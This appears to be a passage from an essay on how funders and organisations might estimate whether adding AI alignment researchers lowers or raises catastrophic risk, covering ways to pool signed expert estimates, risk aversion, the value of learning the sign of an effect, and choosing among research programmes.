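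But zero and negative numbers have no ordinary logarithm. In the example, the expert who answered 0 makes the whole product zero. Without that answer, the product of the two negative numbers is positive, and the formula gives about +11, the same result as if the critics had expected benefits of 10 and 40. If the harshest critic changes her answer from −40 to −140, the result rises to about +13.

Adding a constant to every answer before taking logarithms, and subtracting it afterwards, doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the constant. For the ten experts, the result is −8 if the constant is 41 and +2 if it is 100. A chart with a logarithmic axis can't show harm either, because the axis never reaches zero.

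Negative answers caused trouble in Sempere's *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (2022), which asked six researchers how valuable the larger grants had turned out to be relative to one another. Sempere combined their answers with a geometric mean without having considered that some might be negative, which "wrought havoc" with the results. The input format had a similar flaw because the software read a range such as "1 to 10" as a lognormal distribution, which contains only positive values.

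The participants then discussed the grants for an hour and gave new estimates. One researcher's range for one grant ran from −16 to 54, and the participants still disagreed about how harmful a grant could be. A reader later noticed that the combined range for another grant went down to −73, although no individual had gone below −2.4. Another difficulty was that, before the discussion, a researcher's answers about the same grant often didn't overlap when Sempere asked in two different ways.

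### Ways to combine signed answers

One solution is to ask about benefit and harm separately, as in the survey question proposed earlier, so that the sizes are positive numbers. But the organisation should work out each expert's expected effect before averaging across experts. Suppose one expert sees a 90 per cent chance of a benefit of 10 and a 10 per cent chance of a harm of 10, which comes to +8. Another sees a 30 per cent chance of a benefit of 10 and a 70 per cent chance of a harm of 50, which comes to −32. The mean is −12. Averaging the parts first gives a 60 per cent chance of a benefit of 10 and a 40 per cent chance of a harm of 30, which comes to −6. This halves the net expected harm because the expert who thinks harm more likely also thinks it would be larger.

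Another option is to collect a full distribution from each expert and pool the distributions. The usual method, the linear pool, averages the probabilities that the experts give to each outcome. Researchers who study forecasts also average quantiles, the values given at each level of probability, as in *A Comparison of Aggregation Methods for Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality* (2020), where each team forecast deaths at 23 such levels. The two methods always give the same mean, so the choice between them doesn't affect whether the expected effect is positive, but it can completely change the chance of harm. This is because averaging quantiles hides the disagreement that a survey about harm should reveal. If one expert is certain of +20 and another of −10, the linear pool gives a 50 per cent chance of harm, while averaging quantiles gives +5 for certain.

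*Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) shows that if each expert's range is about as wide as it should be, a linear pool's range is too wide. This problem gets worse as forecasters differ more, so *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* proposes dropping the forecasts with the lowest and highest means before pooling. Trimming suits forecasts of deaths or inflation because people can later check whether it made them more accurate, which nobody can do for forecasts about newcomers to alignment research. With only ten experts, dropping the top and bottom fifth also removes both experts who expect harm.

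Organisations could also pool experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophe with the newcomers, do the same for the probability without them, and subtract one result from the other. Probabilities are never negative, so even a method based on logarithms works. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes the logarithmic pool, which averages the logarithms of the odds rather than the probabilities themselves.

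The choice of pool can change the sign of the estimate, though. Suppose one expert thinks that 100 newcomers would lower the risk from 20 to 19.9 per cent, and another thinks they would raise it from 1 to 1.05 per cent. The linear pool averages the two changes and gives a fall of 250 microdooms. The logarithmic pool gives a rise of about 990, because the second expert expects a much larger proportional change. An organisation that wants to know the expected effect and considers the two experts equally likely to be right should use the linear pool, because it counts each microdoom the same whichever expert it comes from.

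A simple mean assumes that every expert deserves equal trust. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes a method that weights experts by how well they do on an initial test. A survey could test experts with questions about past AI releases, though someone who predicts product launches well may not understand how safety work affects companies. Small changes in the weights can change the result considerably, since counting each of the two critics twice moves the mean from 4 to −0.8. People who expect harm are also probably underrepresented among those who work in the field.

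Any average can also be wrong because it ignores what the experts know. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, a monster is under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and another under the second, and neither saw it. Together they know it is almost certainly under the third, but their average forecast for that bed is only about 50 per cent. Satopää, in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, points out that most common methods always give a result between the lowest and highest forecasts, and that there is no general agreement on which method is right.

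Something similar could happen with harm. Suppose nine experts know only of a benefit of 10 microdooms, so each answers +10. The tenth also knows of a harm of 25 that the others have missed, and answers −15. The mean is +7.5, but if the others heard and accepted her evidence, all ten would answer −15. Experts should therefore give their reasons and see one another's before they give a final answer. The estimates in Sempere's experiment did move closer together after discussion, but Sempere notes that social pressure could have caused this. Keeping the answers from before the discussion would at least show who changed their mind.

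### Risk aversion

So far, a microdoom of harm has counted as much as a microdoom of benefit, but many people don't make decisions that way. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* distinguishes three kinds of risk aversion. Some people give extra weight to the worst states of the world, such as human extinction. Others particularly dislike the possibility that their own action will achieve nothing or make things worse. A third group avoids bets when the odds are mostly guesswork.

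The first kind cannot by itself turn a positive estimate into a reason not to hire. If newcomers lower the risk on average, a catastrophe is less likely once they join, and someone who dreads catastrophe has even more reason to welcome them. The other two kinds can. In Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, Duffy applied six risk-averse weightings to two invented projects that reduce existential risk in general, not specifically from AI. The risky project has more expected value but is more likely to backfire. The conservative one is more likely to have some effect and less likely to do harm. These are the results if the effects last for 10,000 to 100,000 years:

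| Weighting | Risky project | Conservative project |
|---|---|---|
| None (expected value) | 5 | 4 |
| Averse to making no difference or doing harm | −5 | −3 |
| The same, with more weight on larger harms | −5 | −2 |
| Mildly averse to uncertain odds | 3 | 4 |
| More averse to uncertain odds | −5 | 4 |
| Averse to the worst states of the world | 4 | 3 |
| Averse to the worst states and to uncertain odds | −4 | 3 |

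A score of 5 means a value of at least 100,000 units per $1,000, and −5 means a loss of more than 100,000. The units differ between rows, so the useful comparison is between the two projects in the same row. The risky project is worse than doing nothing under four of the six weightings, and the conservative project is worse under two.

Duffy's moderate level of risk aversion describes a person who would give up saving 10 lives for certain only for at least a 5 per cent chance of saving 1,000. Someone guided by expected value would accept a 1 per cent chance, so this person treats 5 per cent as if it were 1 per cent. If they discount other probabilities along a simple power curve, they treat 60 per cent as about 46 per cent. In the worked case with a 40 per cent chance of harm, they start from the worst result, −9.8 microdooms, and add 46 per cent of the 20.3 microdooms that separate it from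 the best. This turns the expected benefit of 2.4 microdooms into a loss of about 0.5. With a 10 per cent chance of harm, the expected benefit falls only from 8.4 to 7.4.

The effect is far stronger for someone who cares only about catastrophes they prevent or cause themselves. On the same curve, a 10 in a million chance of preventing one counts as about 0.02 in a million. This person would refuse work that was 700 times as likely to prevent a catastrophe as to cause one. It is hard to see why anyone else should want them to refuse, since the people a catastrophe would kill have no reason to care who caused it. A milder version could still be useful to someone who suspects their estimates are too optimistic, as Karnofsky thinks people's estimates of their own impact usually are.

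A funder who is averse to uncertain odds, by contrast, gives more weight to the most pessimistic estimates. In the ten-expert example, this has the same effect as counting the two critics twice. The funder might do this just because the estimates vary so much, without thinking the critics are better informed.

Funders can also reduce the chance of doing harm by supporting several kinds of work. *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* argues that aversion to risk and aversion to uncertain odds can each be a good reason to divide money between charities instead of giving it all to the most promising one. Wiblin suggested that doubling every kind of AI safety work would surely have better than 51 to 49 odds of helping. Karnofsky agreed for a related reason, which is that chance errors partly cancel when many people work on a problem.

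Suppose each of 1,100 researchers has a 51 per cent chance of lowering the risk by 10 microdooms and a 49 per cent chance of raising it by 10. If their effects are independent, the chance that they lower the risk overall is about 74 per cent. With 10,000 researchers it is about 98 per cent. But if one shared cause determines whether they all help or all do harm, such as whether visible progress on safety speeds up the race between companies, the chance stays at 51 per cent. Most of the arguments about harm describe shared causes like this, so adding researchers raises the chance of an overall reduction in risk by less than the independent case suggests.

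### What it is worth to learn the sign

In the worked case with a 40 per cent chance of harm, an organisation that hires without further research gains an average of 2.4 microdooms per hire. If it could first find out for certain whether added researchers help, it would hire only if they do, gaining 10.5 microdooms in 60 per cent of cases and nothing in the rest, an average of 6.3. That information is therefore worth 3.9 microdooms per hire, more than the 2.4 gained by hiring without it. With a 10 per cent chance of harm, it would be worth only about 1 microdoom.

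The information is most valuable near the break-even point, at about 5 microdooms per hire, and its total value grows with the number of decisions. For 100 hires with a 40 per cent chance of harm, it is worth 390 microdooms. A study that took one of those hires would be justified if it had even a 1 per cent chance of settling the question in time.

Real studies are less conclusive. Suppose a study of added researchers is correct 75 per cent of the time. If the chance of harm was 40 per cent before the study, a finding of harm raises it to 67 per cent and the organisation stops hiring, so the study is worth about 1.4 microdooms per hire. If the chance was 10 per cent, the same finding raises it only to 25 per cent. The organisation hires anyway, so the study is worth nothing for this decision. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that safety work helps can therefore reasonably decline to fund research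 that a less confident colleague considers essential.

The value of more research also depends on how easily a person's estimate would change. Schmied puts the chance that the field has done net good at 60 per cent, but says this belief has very little resilience, meaning that modest new evidence could shift it a lot. One more paper would be less useful to someone who had reached 60 per cent after years of careful study.

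### Choosing among research programmes

The organisation in that example had to hire everyone or no one, but a funder can choose between programmes, some of which may help while others do harm. Suppose 100 people apply for funding. Sixty of them would each lower the risk by 10.5 microdooms, and 40 would each raise it by 9.8. Funding everyone lowers the risk by about 240 microdooms. Funding only the 60 who help lowers it by about 630, or by about 1,050 if the money saved pays for 40 more people like them.

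This requires knowing which applicants would do harm. If a reviewer classifies each applicant correctly 75 per cent of the time, the funder supports 45 of the useful people and 10 of the harmful ones, and the risk falls by about 370 microdooms, which is still better than funding everyone. If the reviewer is right only half the time, the risk falls by about 120, half as much as without a reviewer. The reviewer has to be right at least 62 per cent of the time to do better than funding everyone. If the money saved goes to other applicants, any accuracy better than chance helps. Since experts disagree about whose work does harm, 62 per cent may be hard to reach.

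A common way of comparing problems makes such choices harder. It multiplies how large a problem is, how neglected it is, and how easily people could solve it. None of these factors is negative, so the worst possible programme scores zero. *Assessment of AI safety agendas*, a reply to AE Studio's description of its research plans, suggests adding a factor for uncertainty about whether a programme's effect is positive or negative. A funder could also score benefit and harm separately, then subtract harm from benefit. The separate scores would show whether a low total meant the programme was weak or risky.

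Separate scores would also help the funder find conditions that reduce the harm while keeping the benefit. Our engineer's work might become acceptable if she withheld a method that makes chatbots more useful until her colleagues had tested it on stronger models. A theorist could agree to consult people at several companies before publishing a result that might make a nearly safe system profitable. Neither condition would do much to reduce a harm that comes simply from the size of a company's safety team.

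### Whether weak numbers for harm help

Nobody has measured the probability of harm in any of these examples, and a sceptic can reasonably say that inventing one adds noise to an already poor estimate. If the chance of harm could be anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent, the worked case gives anything from +2.4 to −1.7 microdooms, so whoever picks the probability decides whether the result is positive or negative. Rethink Priorities similarly warns that using a range of possible values in its own model can create a false sense that the team has accounted for what it doesn't know.

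Speculative harms are also easy to invent for almost any project. Karnofsky says that malaria bed nets, too, would have close to even odds of doing good or harm if people judged them by their effects on all future generations. Such odds are therefore no stronger a reason to stop alignment research than to stop distributing bed nets.

But leaving harm out of the estimate sets its chance at zero, which is harder to defend than 10 per cent, because RLHF and the founding of the leading companies give at least some reason to think that safety work can backfire. The sceptic's objection applies more to harms with no known mechanism, since unforeseen benefits are about as likely. An estimate can include a harm with a known mechanism even if the size of the harm is a guess, as long as it also shows how the result changes with different guesses.

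In the worked case, a funder doesn't need to know whether the chance of harm is 5 or 15 per cent, because the expected effect is well above zero either way. If the chance is between 40 and 60 per cent, refining the estimate won't help much. The funder would learn more by finding out whether the next group of researchers will work on products, and whether companies have ever released a system because of work like theirs.
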